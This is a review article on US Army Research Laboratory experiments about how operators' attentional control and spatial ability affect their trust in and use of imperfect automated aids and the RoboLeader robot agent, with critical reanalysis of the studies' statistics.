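# Individual differences in soldiers' trust of robotic teammates

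## What does it mean to trust a robot the right amount, and how is it measured?

Research on trust in robotic teammates examines how soldiers come to depend on robots and the software that directs them, and why some depend on them too much or too little. It is part of human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Much of the research on differences between operators comes from the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), where psychologists have had people work with simulated robots, given them imperfect help and looked at who used it well.

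A gunner in an armoured vehicle has to divide attention between watching for nearby enemies, talking to the crew and, in some Army plans, operating a robot some distance away. Software can do some of this work, such as pointing the gunner towards a likely target or planning the robot's route. But the software is sometimes wrong and the gunner has little time to check it, so some gunners act on its mistakes and others ignore correct advice.

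### Where the question came from

The ARL work grew out of Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan in the 2000s for a new family of vehicles and robots. The planned tank had a crew of three: commander, driver and gunner. Chen and Terrence (2008) explain in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* that no crew member was dedicated to operating the robot. In a 2005 computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often and so was the most likely candidate to operate it. But in the same model, the gunner sometimes stopped finding and engaging targets, the gunner's main job, to deal with the robot, and steering the robot by hand consistently overloaded the gunner.

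Simulator experiments also found that people spotted fewer targets around their own vehicle as the robot task got harder. ARL then tried an aid that cued the gunner to the direction of a target, partly through a vibrating belt. *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues' 2008 summary of a five-year Army programme, reports that correct identifications rose from 52% to 84% when the cues were always right. No real target recogniser is always right, so the next experiments used an aid that made mistakes. The kind of mistake had no overall effect on how many targets people found, but Barnes and colleagues were convinced that the averages hid the main result, which was that it affected particular people considerably, in opposite directions.

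RoboLeader, which came a little later, is a software agent that makes limited decisions of its own and acts as an intermediary between one human operator and a team of simulated ground robots (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010, *RoboLeader*). If a robot's planned route runs into a hostile or blocked area, the agent plots a tight detour that rejoins the old route. If new intelligence makes a location urgent, the agent diverts a robot there, then sends it on to its original destination. The operator sees the proposed route on a map and either accepts or changes it.

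In the first RoboLeader experiment, 30 people from the Orlando area ran four or eight robots, some with the RoboLeader agent and some without it. Each mission included six events that required a new route. The robots could not recognise targets, so the operators searched the video themselves for insurgents and bombs. Those with RoboLeader finished in about 20.7 minutes, compared with 23.8 for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in targets found. RoboLeader made no errors in that experiment. In a second experiment, 40 people worked with a version that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Chen and Barnes describe this second experiment in a paper reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013).

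### Attitude, use and performance

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they distinguish this attitude from behaviour. Beliefs about a machine influence trust, and trust influences the intention to use the machine, but that intention leads to use only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect use, whatever they think of the machine.

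Use itself has two parts when the machine gives alerts. Compliance means acting when the machine gives an alert or a recommendation. Reliance means taking no precautions when it gives none. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation.) The distinction matters because aids fail in different ways. Chen and Terrence built two aids, each correct on 12 of 20 occasions:

| On 20 occasions, 10 with an enemy present | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
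|---|---|---|
| Enemy present, alert given | 10 | 2 |
| Enemy present, no alert | 0 | 8 |
| No enemy, alert given | 8 | 0 |
| No enemy, no alert | 2 | 10 |

Both aids were 60% reliable, but gunners needed to use them differently. They could trust the false-alarm-prone aid when it was silent but needed to check its alerts. They could act on every alert from the miss-prone aid but learn very little from its silence. A gunner who knew only that the aids were 60% reliable could not have worked out how to use either one. Earlier experiments suggested that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, though at least one found that false alarms reduce both.

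Calibration is how well a person's trust in a machine, or use of it, matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust when trust falls short of them. The corresponding failures of use are misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

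Complacency is a narrower idea. It means failing to check an imperfect machine when one should. Researchers sometimes use the word too broadly. Chen and colleagues reported complacency among the people who had RoboLeader because they enlarged the robots' video feeds less often by clicking on them. But RoboLeader planned routes without error and had no part in finding targets, so these operators had no bad advice to catch. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which left less time for clicking, and the number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found. RoboLeader's presence changed how people used the display, but these results don't clearly show that it made them complacent.

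People's stated trust in a machine, their use of it and their performance can show different patterns even within one experiment. Chen and Terrence divided 24 students by their self-rated attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will. The two halves differed in how the two faulty aids affected the number of targets they found, but their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. The same mismatch between performance and stated trust appeared among the 40 people in the second RoboLeader experiment.

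Chen and Terrence nevertheless concluded that the students with low attentional control trusted the aid more, and Barnes and colleagues interpreted the result the same way. The experimenters inferred compliance from the number of targets the students found, reasoning that anyone who obeyed every alert from an aid that never missed should have found over 80% of them. They then inferred trust from compliance. But a student who was too busy to check the alerts would have produced the same numbers. The questionnaire does not resolve this, since samples of 24 and 40 could easily miss a moderate difference in stated trust.

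### Six suggestions, four of them right

Calibrating trust well takes more than knowing how often an agent is right. Suppose an agent makes six suggestions, four right and two wrong. A person decides correctly by accepting a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one.

If an agent makes six suggestions, four right and two wrong, an operator who accepts them all makes four correct decisions and one who rejects them all makes two. A third operator has learned that the agent is right two times in three and so accepts its suggestions two times in three, but at random. On average, this operator accepts 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 of the right suggestions and rejects 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 of the wrong ones, for a total of 3.3 correct decisions. That is fewer than the first operator makes, even though the third operator's acceptance rate matches the agent's reliability.

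More generally, an operator who accepts advice at random with probability *p* makes 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* correct decisions on average, which is highest when *p* is 1. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore does best to accept all of it, provided that the two kinds of mistake are equally serious. In a real mission they may not be, because an unnecessary detour wastes a few minutes, while a missed ambush could lead to the loss of the vehicle.

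To get more than four decisions right, the operator has to tell the good suggestions from the bad. Someone who accepts exactly four of the six can end up with two, four or six correct decisions, depending on which four. This skill is close to what Lee and See call "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust follows changes in what the machine can do. Experimenters therefore learn little about calibration from counting accepted suggestions alone. They need to know how often people accepted the good suggestions and how often they accepted the bad ones.

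### The trust questionnaire

Researchers usually measure stated trust with a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. An earlier Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), describes how the scale was developed. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped choose words related to trust. Then 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, and participants in a third study judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers grouped the words statistically and based the questionnaire on those groups.

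ARL adapted the items to its own aids. For example, the students in Chen and Terrence's study rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the cueing system was "dependable" or that it "can be deceptive".

The scale has known faults. In the HRI Scale Database entry *Trust in Automation* (2025), expert reviewers object that participants rated single words, whereas the finished scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The meaning of the total score is also disputed. In the original study, the higher a word's rating for trust, the lower its rating for distrust, with correlations of about −.95. Jian and colleagues therefore treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, and users of the scale normally reverse the five distrust items and combine them with the seven trust items.

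Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analyzed 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six ARL studies; they do not give the participants' occupations. They found two related factors, trust and distrust, and recommend scoring them separately. The scoring method can change a result. In one study of 20 people, the combined score fell clearly when participants had to fill in missing parts of the agent's reasoning themselves. Scored separately, the trust items fell only marginally and the distrust items showed no reliable change. The second RoboLeader experiment used a combined score, so it could have missed a difference that appeared only in the trust items or only in the distrust items.

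Even a flawless questionnaire would measure only a person's attitude. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, which examines whether the survey itself biases people's answers, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note that trust may not perfectly predict reliance or compliance. Other questionnaires cover beliefs about automation in general and attitudes that may make a person prone to complacency.

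### Measuring the operator

ARL measured attentional control with a survey by Derryberry and Reed. Chen and Terrence describe it as having 21 items, although the copy in their appendix has 20. People rate statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another" on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "always". The answers are consistent with one another (an internal reliability of .88), and Derryberry and Reed found that high scorers were better at resisting distraction in a laboratory task. But the survey measures what people believe about their own attention, so ARL calls the result *perceived* attentional control. In ARL's earlier experiments, scores were positively but rather weakly related to actual multitasking.

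Measures of spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating objects and orienting oneself in space, are firmer because people have to solve problems. In the cube comparison test, they have three minutes to judge whether the two cubes in each of 21 drawn pairs could be the same cube after rotation. The spatial orientation test, modelled on an earlier test of judging compass directions, has 32 questions on a computer, which records accuracy and speed. ARL combined the results into one score.

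Studies measure gaming experience much less thoroughly. The ARL background questionnaire asks how often a person plays computer or video games, with six answers from "daily" to "never", and then which types of game they play. The studies usually count people who play daily or weekly as frequent gamers. The frequency question doesn't distinguish someone who plays card games every day from someone who plays shooting games every day.

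ARL often used a median split to turn scores into groups, counting everyone above the middle score as "high" and everyone below it as "low". *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, an ARL chapter on the gunner experiments, describes this procedure for spatial ability. The split makes results easy to plot, but it puts people with nearly identical scores on either side of the middle into opposite groups. "High" is also relative to the sample, so a soldier who counts as "high" among other soldiers might count as "low" among pilots. Dividing people by several factors at once can leave very small groups. When Chen and Terrence divided their 24 students by type of aid, spatial ability and attentional control, two of the eight groups contained one person each.

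### Who took part

Many participants in the core ARL experiments were students or other civilians. The first gunner experiment in the ARL chapter, with error-free cues, used 20 college students. Chen and Terrence's 24 participants came from the University of Central Florida, and the two RoboLeader experiments recruited 30 and 40 people from the Orlando area at $15 an hour. They learned the tasks in one to two and a half hours. They also had little to lose if they missed a simulated insurgent, which is a problem for research on trust because Lee and See's definition requires that the person be vulnerable if the machine fails. The results apply to serving crews only to the extent that soldiers, who have more training and much more at stake, respond to a machine's errors in the same way.

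## Does attentional control change how operators use an unreliable aid?

People who find it hard to do several things at once have good reason to rely on an automated aid and may suffer most when it misses something, whereas people who multitask easily can more safely doubt the aid but may ignore good advice. Chen and Terrence found signs of this pattern in their gunner experiment with 24 students. They looked at differences between participants because they suspected these might explain why earlier experiments had disagreed about whether false alarms and misses affect operators in separate ways.

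### Three tasks at once

Each student played the gunner of a tank travelling along a 4.3-kilometre route past ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians. The student turned the tank's sensors with a joystick, fired on the enemies and reported the civilians aloud. The student also had to run a robot, shown on a second screen, that was searching for targets somewhere else. Every 33 seconds a synthetic voice asked a question, for example where the enemy was in relation to the robot, or whether a radio call sign was one of three the student had to remember.

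Each student did three versions of the robot task, for 15 minutes each. In the easiest, the robot drove itself and the student watched its video. In the next, the student also examined still images from the robot's scans. In the hardest, the student drove the robot with a joystick. The students' workload ratings rose from 61 to 70 to 78 across the three.

The aid helped only with finding enemies near the tank. It indicated a direction through one of eight vibrating units on a belt and a dot on a diagram of the vehicle. Twelve students had the version prone to false alarms, and 12 had the one prone to misses. According to the later ARL chapter *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, the experimenters told the students that the cues were unreliable. They chose a reliability of 60% because they hoped a poor aid would bring out the differences between people.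 Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that an aid tended to be worse than none when its reliability was below about 70%.

Suppose a gunner searches whenever the aid gives an alert and at no other time. In 15 minutes, the false-alarm-prone aid gives 18 alerts, ten for enemies and eight for empty ground. The gunner wastes eight searches but can find all ten enemies. The miss-prone aid gives only two alerts in the same time. Both are correct, but the gunner can find at most two of the ten enemies, or 20%.

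The table compares those figures with the students' performance, averaged over the three robot tasks. "Low" and "high" refer to perceived attentional control, split at the median.

| Enemies found | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on cues alone (calculated maximum) | 100% | 20% |
| Low scorers | 73% (5 students) | 50% (7 students) |
| High scorers | 60% (7 students) | 62% (5 students) |

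The low scorers found more enemies than the high scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid, but fewer with the miss-prone aid. This crossover, for which the experiment is known, was statistically significant, with F(1,16) = 7.358. An F value compares the difference between groups with the variation among people within them, and in a design of this size it has to exceed about 4.49 to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the robot task, the number of targets found through the robot's cameras showed a similar crossover, with F(1,16) = 4.801. Answers to the spoken questions showed the same tendency, but it was not significant.

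In the journal version of the study, *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks*, Chen and Terrence (2009) reported that false alarms were worse for people with high perceived attentional control and misses were worse for people with low. The table fits the finding for low scorers well. It fits the finding for high scorers less well, since they found almost the same number of enemies with either aid, and the ARL chapter describes their performance as similar in both conditions.

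### What did the students do with the cues?

Chen and Terrence had no record of which alerts each student followed or where the students were looking, so they inferred an explanation from the scores. They thought the low scorers followed the alerts and assumed no enemy was present when the aid was silent. Following the alerts helped these students when the aid never missed an enemy, but trusting its silence hurt them when it missed eight out of ten. In their view, the high scorers doubted the false-alarm-prone aid and so ignored some correct alerts, but they kept searching for themselves when the aid was miss-prone.

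The figures for the miss-prone aid support only a mild version of this claim. The low scorers found five enemies in ten, though the aid had pointed to just two. They must have found at least three without help, so they took some precautions when the aid was silent. The high scorers found at least four without help. The two groups differed by about one enemy per 15-minute scenario.

The experiment with faulty aids had no unaided group, but the earlier experiment, which used only the two harder robot tasks, allows a rough comparison. Students with no aid in that experiment found 52% of the enemies. On the same two tasks, high scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid found 53%, about what one would expect if they had ignored it, while low scorers with that aid found 69%. This fits Chen and Terrence's account, but the comparison is between different groups of students.

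Chen and Terrence also used the number of civilians reported to infer where gunners were looking. The aid never cued civilians, so a gunner could spot them only by watching the scene around the tank. High scorers reported more civilians with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, while low scorers reported about the same number with both. Chen and Terrence concluded that the high scorers had responded sensibly to the miss-prone aid by looking around more.

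They report that result, F(1,16) = 3.602, as significant at the 5% level, but it falls short of the critical value of about 4.49, and the correct probability is close to .08. The ARL chapter repeats the mistake, even though the same paragraph correctly treats an F of 3.3 for the type of aid as not significant. The result about civilians is therefore weak evidence at best, and it was the experiment's only evidence about where the high scorers directed their attention.

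### Equal trust, different use

The low scorers seemed to depend more on the aid, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Chen and Terrence pointed to workload and self-confidence to explain this. They suggested that people with low attentional control found the three tasks hard to combine and had to depend on whatever help was available, while people with high attentional control preferred to depend on themselves.

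The explanation draws on experiments by Lee and Moray, who found that operators tended to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automation, and to use the automation when the reverse was true. Two gunners could therefore give an aid the same score on a trust questionnaire and still use it differently. If both rate it 4 out of 7, a gunner who rates their own searching at 6 will search without the aid, and one who rates it at 2 will follow the aid's cues.

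This explanation is a reasonable way to reconcile the results without assuming any difference in trust, but Chen and Terrence did not measure self-confidence in the gunnery task. Their closest measure was the attentional control survey, in which participants rated their own attentional control. A high score may come partly from real skill and partly from a good opinion of oneself. If self-opinion matters more, the experiment was about confidence, and a test of actual attention might have grouped participants differently. Chen and Terrence recommended that later studies add such a test.

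The ARL chapter instead suggests that people's answers may not reflect their "actual trust", by which it means their use of the aid. This removes the distinction between attitude and behaviour. It also makes the claim that low scorers trusted the aid more impossible to refute, since no questionnaire answer could count against it.

Chen and Terrence also explained the difference partly by workload, pointing to a trend in their results. Among students with the miss-prone aid, those who scored low on attentional control found 60% of the enemies while watching the robot's video, 49% while also examining its images and 40% while driving it. The high scorers stayed about level, at 62%, 60% and 64%. Chen and Terrence took this to mean that people with low attentional control rely more heavily on an aid as their workload increases.

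A direct comparison of the two groups of students found no significant difference (F(1,10) = 1.4). The ARL chapter also reports that the low scorers' drop between the easiest and the hardest robot task was significant when tested alone. But a significant drop in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ.

Overload is also a simpler explanation for the drop. A gunner busy steering a robot has less time to look around and to act on a cue, so overload would lower scores with both aids. Low scorers with the *false-alarm-prone* aid did get worse too, from 82% while watching the video to 66% with the images and 72% while driving. Heavier reliance on the aid would explain only the drop in the miss-prone group, because the false-alarm-prone aid never missed an enemy and relying on it more should have kept scores up.

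### How much can 24 students show?

The raw averages given above understate the crossover because the groups were unbalanced in spatial ability, which also went with finding more enemies. The table of results at the end of the ARL report shows that four of the five low scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid had low spatial ability, while five of the seven high scorers with that aid had high spatial ability. The low scorers found more enemies despite this disadvantage.

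Chen and Terrence's analysis allowed for the imbalance by also dividing people by spatial ability, which produced eight groups, and weighting each group equally. With this weighting, the low scorers found 83% of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49% with the miss-prone one, while the high scorers found 53% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 70% with the miss-prone one. In these averages, each half of the sample did better with a different aid. The averages also reproduce the published F value.

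But equal weighting gave great influence to the two students who each had a group to themselves. One, a low scorer with the false-alarm-prone aid, found every enemy in all three scenarios. The other, a high scorer with the miss-prone aid, found 80% to 90%. Both fit the crossover very well. Recalculating from the published figures without them, while still adjusting for spatial ability, gives an F of about 2.5, but significance requires about 4.45. Keeping all 24 students but not adjusting for spatial ability gives about 2.2, also well short.

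The direction of the effect stays the same under these changes. At both low and high spatial ability, students who scored low on attentional control did better than high scorers with the false-alarm-prone aid and worse with the miss-prone one. But the statistical confidence is lost, because it depends on two people and on one way of dividing up the rest.

Chen and Terrence also looked for the crossover in four outcomes (enemies, civilians, robot targets and spoken questions), which increases the risk of a false positive. If attentional control made no difference, four independent tests would still have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. A common, rather strict remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25%. The gunnery result, with a probability of about 1.5%, narrowly misses that threshold, and the robot result, at about 4.4%,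 clearly misses it. The similar patterns across tasks are encouraging, but they are not separate confirmations because they all come from the same 24 people.

Small samples limit any study of individual differences, however careful the analysis. With 24 people, a correlation between a personal trait and an outcome must reach about .40 to be significant, and with 12, the number who used each aid, it must reach about .58. Many real relations between a questionnaire and a complicated task are weaker than that. If the true correlation were .30, a study of 24 people would detect it only about three times in ten, and the estimate would then be too high, because only correlations of about .40 or more would be significant.

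Splitting people at the median also weakens the test. When scores follow a bell curve, the split reduces a correlation by about a fifth, so a true .30 becomes about .24. The loss of statistical power is roughly the same as from dropping a third of the participants. A better analysis would have kept the full range of scores and tested whether the benefit of one aid over the other changed steadily as attentional control rose.

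### RoboLeader makes mistakes

The follow-up was a pair of RoboLeader experiments that Chen and Barnes published in 2012 and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory later reprinted. The first used an error-free agent, so it could not test the crossover. Participants with high and low attentional control scores did not differ significantly in how many targets they found, but the high scorers rated their workload lower.

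In the second experiment, Chen and Barnes had RoboLeader make mistakes. They assigned 40 people from the Orlando area to four versions of it, ten to each. Each version was prone to either false alarms or misses and was either 60% or 90% reliable. Every participant supervised four robots and searched their video for insurgents. Participants also had to watch four gauges, press a button whenever one went out of range, and type answers to questions that came every 30 seconds. They did this in two scenarios of about half an hour each.

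The false-alarm-prone versions included five events that required a new route, and RoboLeader proposed one for each. It also proposed needless changes, four in the 60% version and one in the 90% version. The miss-prone versions included ten events. RoboLeader proposed a route for eight of them in the 90% version but only two in the 60% version, and the operator had to notice the rest and plan those routes. Operators with a miss-prone agent therefore had more to do, regardless of how much they trusted it. Chen and Barnes doubted that the extra planning mattered much, because people found about as many insurgents when they had to plan eight routes as when they had to plan two. They thought the need to keep watching the map mattered more.

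With the miss-prone agent, low scorers on the attentional control survey handled significantly fewer of the necessary route changes than high scorers, F(1,18) = 6.0. Nearly all of the difference came from the 60% version, in which low scorers handled 60% of the changes and high scorers 73%. With the 90% version, both groups handled 76%. Only ten people used the 60% version, so this comparison involves even fewer people than those in the gunner experiment.

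High scorers also reset the gauges faster, especially when RoboLeader was less reliable. The published figures for that result are inconsistent. The reported F of 84.7 implies an effect size of about .71, but the reported effect size is .31, which corresponds to an F of about 16. Either F would be significant. When Chen and Barnes analyzed all the tasks together, high scorers outperformed low scorers with the miss-prone agent, F(5,14) = 4.50, but the difference was not significant with the false-alarm-prone agent.

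Only half of the crossover recurred. People with low perceived attentional control again did worse than others when the aid missed things, but they did not do better than others when it gave false alarms, and the high scorers showed no sign of being put off by those false alarms. The evidence for the half that recurred is also incomplete, because Chen and Barnes report separate tests for the two kinds of agent. Unlike Chen and Terrence, they do not report a direct test of whether attentional control mattered more with one kind than with the other.

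Chen and Barnes attributed the missing half to a difference in how much effort it took to check a cue. In the gunner experiment, the robot and the tank's surroundings appeared on separate screens, and checking a cue meant turning the sensors and searching. A high scorer who had met several false alarms might well have decided that the next cue was not worth checking. In the RoboLeader experiment, everything was on one screen. Each real event put a red or blue square on the map and false alarms did not, so operators could tell them apart at a glance. Missed events remained hard to find because operators had to notice a new square without any prompt while busy with other tasks.

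The explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by giving people the same false-alarm-prone aid, with quick checks for some and slow checks for others. But the two experiments differed in other ways that could have produced the same result. Chen and Barnes told their participants which kind of mistake the agent was prone to, whereas the gunners, by the chapter's account, were told only that the cues were unreliable. A person who knows that an agent gives needless alerts but never misses anything also knows what to check. The route task also left little room for a difference to appear, since people with the false-alarm-prone agent averaged between 95% and 98%. The other tasks left more room, but they showed no significant difference either.

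### Saving effort, or running out of it

Chen and Barnes also proposed a reason why low scorers might depend more on an aid. They borrowed the idea of the "cognitive miser" from Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who argued that people with less attentional control save mental effort by simplifying complicated tasks. An operator with an aid can do this by treating every alert as a target, assuming there is no target when there is no alert, and no longer checking the evidence. An operator who does this misses few targets with a false-alarm-prone aid but many with a miss-prone one.

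Chen and Barnes looked for a trade-off between tasks, which would suggest that low scorers were saving effort in this way, but found none. With the miss-prone agent, low scorers performed poorly on all the tasks, rather than, for example, neglecting the routes and doing well on the gauges. Chen and Barnes concluded that the deficit seemed to have more to do with attentional ability than with a deliberate strategy.

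That conclusion changes the answer about use, because a cognitive miser chooses to depend on the machine, whereas someone who has run out of attention does not. One could try to persuade the miser to depend on it less. The person short of attention misses a new square on the map because they were looking at a gauge, whatever they think of RoboLeader. Both would score equally poorly with a miss-prone aid, but a shortage of attention also explains the poor scores on the other tasks.

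People with high and low perceived attentional control did not differ significantly in stated trust in either experiment, so stated trust gives no reason to prefer the first explanation. Stated trust also did not differ between people with the false-alarm-prone agent and people with the miss-prone one. Across both experiments, perceived attentional control was related to performance under some conditions, but its relation to use is still only inferred.

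### Later evidence

This literature is smaller than it looks because the same experiments appear in several publications. The 2008 ARL report, the 2009 journal article and the ARL chapter all describe the same 24 students. In *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, Chen (2011) reviewed the three gunner experiments together and concluded that attentional control significantly affected how people interacted with unreliable automation. However, only the experiment with those 24 students used an unreliable aid.

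The RoboLeader result also appeared twice. Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) reported the experiment with the 60% and 90% versions in a conference paper, *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control Of Multiple Ground Robots*. They wrote that attentional control affected how well people managed several tasks together, especially the secondary ones, which were the gauges and the spoken questions. Their summary is more modest than the language of the gunner studies, since they described an effect on performance and made no claim about trust or use. If we count each experiment once, the evidence on attentional control and these two kinds of error comes from 64 people, and no larger repeat of the gunner experiment seems to have followed.

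A later study, *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), had participants with low or high attentional control search for visual and auditory targets. The abstract describes them only as operators. Some could choose among four levels of automation, while the others had to work with a fixed level. Participants with lower attentional control preferred more automation.

This is better evidence about use than the gunner experiment, because the researchers observed a choice instead of inferring it from the number of targets found. It supports the part of Chen and Terrence's account in which people who struggle to divide their attention turn to the machine for help. It does not bear on the crossover, which concerns the effects of different kinds of error by the machine. People in the study also performed better with a fixed level of automation than when they chose their own, so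 the level a person prefers may not be the one that helps most.

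## Does spatial ability change how much help an operator needs from a robot agent?

Some people can check a robot agent's advice much faster than others. The operator has to find the right video feed, work out which way the camera is pointing and match the picture to the map, all of which draw on spatial ability. In the second RoboLeader experiment, people with higher spatial ability scanned the robots' video faster and found more targets. They also had better situation awareness, meaning they had a better understanding of what was around them, what it meant and what was likely to happen next.

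Operators who scan quickly may therefore depend less on the agent, because they can check it faster and so check it more often. Suppose an agent is wrong one time in ten and an unnoticed mistake takes 60 seconds to fix. Accepting a suggestion unchecked then loses six seconds on average. An operator who can check it in four seconds saves time by checking, while one who needs nine seconds saves time by accepting it and fixing the occasional mistake. Both are using their time sensibly, even if the second looks complacent, and both could give the agent the same trust rating because they agree about how often it is wrong.

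The faster scanning has been observed, but the rest is a hypothesis. To test it, experimenters would need an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, a record of which suggestions people check and how long each check takes, and separate counts of the good and bad suggestions they accept. They could make checking equally quick for everyone, perhaps by putting the relevant camera image beside each suggestion. If the hypothesis is right, people with high and low spatial ability should then depend on the agent about equally. If the difference remained, something else, such as confidence, would have to explain it.

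### Steering a robot by hand

Some early evidence on spatial ability comes from people who had no agent to help them. In *The Effects of Operator Spatial Perception and Sensory Feedback on Human-Robot Teleoperation* (Lathan and Tracey, 2002), participants steered a remote robot through a maze and took four spatial tests, two of recognition and two of manipulation. Those with higher scores finished the maze faster and made fewer errors. The abstract doesn't say whether the participants were soldiers.

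Lathan and Tracey also varied the combination of pictures, sound and vibration that operators received from the robot. To their surprise, this made no significant difference to performance overall, but the effect of the feedback did depend on the operator's spatial ability. Because the robot was steered by hand and gave no advice, these results cannot show whether operators with higher spatial ability depend less on a machine.

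### Can an aid close the gap?

In *Effects of tactile cueing on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks* (2008), Chen and Terrence examined spatial ability in 20 college students who did the gunner's job and the robot task together. This was the gunner experiment with error-free cues, which came before the one with faulty aids. The students worked sometimes with no aid and sometimes with cues from the vibrating belt, either alone or with a visual display. Those with higher spatial ability generally did better at both jobs, but when the aid was available, students with lower spatial ability did the robot task as well as the others.

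The aid didn't help with the robot task itself, so it probably helped by giving the students more time to look at the robot's screen. A student who struggles to steer a robot gains more from that extra time than one who finds it easy, so the gap can close even if both follow the cues equally often. With only 20 students, though, a modest gap could have remained without being statistically significant.

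When both kinds of cue were available, students with low spatial ability preferred the visual ones and students with high spatial ability preferred the vibrating belt. Chen and Terrence's conference paper *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks* (2008) also links the preference to attentional control. The result is awkward for designers because the belt leaves the eyes free for the robot's screen, but the students who most needed time for the robot preferred to look at a diagram. They may have preferred it because it shows where to point the sensors, whereas a buzz on the left hip has to be translated into a direction. The students' stated preference between two displays is little evidence of how much they trusted the aid behind them.

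The later experiment with faulty cues had no unaided group, so it could not show whether faulty help narrows the gap as reliable help seemed to.

A larger experiment varied two kinds of help separately. In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues (2008) had 64 students from the University of Central Florida and the United States Military Academy each run four missions with one ground robot. The robot either drove itself or needed steering, and it either had or lacked an aid for recognising targets. The analysis used the full range of spatial scores instead of splitting them at the median. Students with higher spatial ability tended to have better situation awareness, F(1,57) = 7.5. The effect of spatial ability on situation awareness, and on the number of threats students noticed along the route, depended on the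 combination of self-driving and target aid. Chen and colleagues do not describe the pattern, so it is unclear whether more help narrowed the gap between students with higher and lower spatial ability.

Researchers outside the Army found that the display matters too. *Effects of Spatial Ability on Multi-robot Control Tasks* (Chien, Wang and Lewis, 2011) reanalyzed two simulated search-and-rescue experiments with paid volunteers from the University of Pittsburgh community. In the first, 60 people worked in pairs to supervise 24 robots. Those who scored higher on a test of imagining another viewpoint reported less workload (r = −.36) and deleted fewer of the marks they had placed on the map.

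In the second, 30 people supervised 12 robots, once with streaming video and once with a queue of images taken from it. The queue cut wrong marks from about 2.3 to 1.2 per person, and Chien and colleagues concluded that it particularly helped people with low spatial ability. They based this on spatial scores correlating significantly with wrong marks in the video condition (r = −.41) but only marginally in the queue condition (r = −.35). Those correlations are almost the same, so there is little reason to think from them that the queue reduced mistakes more for people with low spatial ability than for others.

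### RoboLeader runs a convoy

*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined how much of an operator's work RoboLeader should take over. The participants were 30 paid adults from the Orlando area, aged about 25 on average. Each acted as the commander of a vehicle travelling through a simulated town in convoy with a drone and a ground robot.

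The commander kept the vehicles the right distance apart by pausing and restarting them, and changed the route when a fire, a roadblock or an intelligence report required it. The commander also watched cameras covering all sides of the vehicle and clicked on any armed civilians or armed vehicles. Five times in each mission, the screen went blank and the commander answered a question that tested situation awareness, for example by marking the robot's position on a paper map.

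Everyone did three missions of roughly 25 to 40 minutes, one at each level of help. At the lowest level, they did everything themselves. At the middle level, RoboLeader kept the vehicles spaced. At the highest, it also proposed new routes. Wright and colleagues call this level "Fully Autonomous", although the commander still had to approve or change each route. RoboLeader did not look for targets at any level.

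| Average for all 30 people | No help | Spacing | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Time spent looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Time spent looking at the front centre camera | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |

People found significantly more targets with either level of help than with none, and their workload ratings fell with each increase in help. Situation awareness did not change significantly. The last two rows suggest that people found more targets because they watched the road more. Once RoboLeader kept the spacing, they spent about half as much of their time looking at the map and more of it looking at the road ahead. They hardly changed where they looked when RoboLeader also proposed routes.

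The effect of the level of help differed significantly between people with high and low scores on the spatial orientation test, F(2,27) = 4.03, p = .030. The low scorers found more targets with each increase in help. The high scorers did best when RoboLeader handled only the spacing. When it also proposed routes, their performance dropped to about the low scorers' level.

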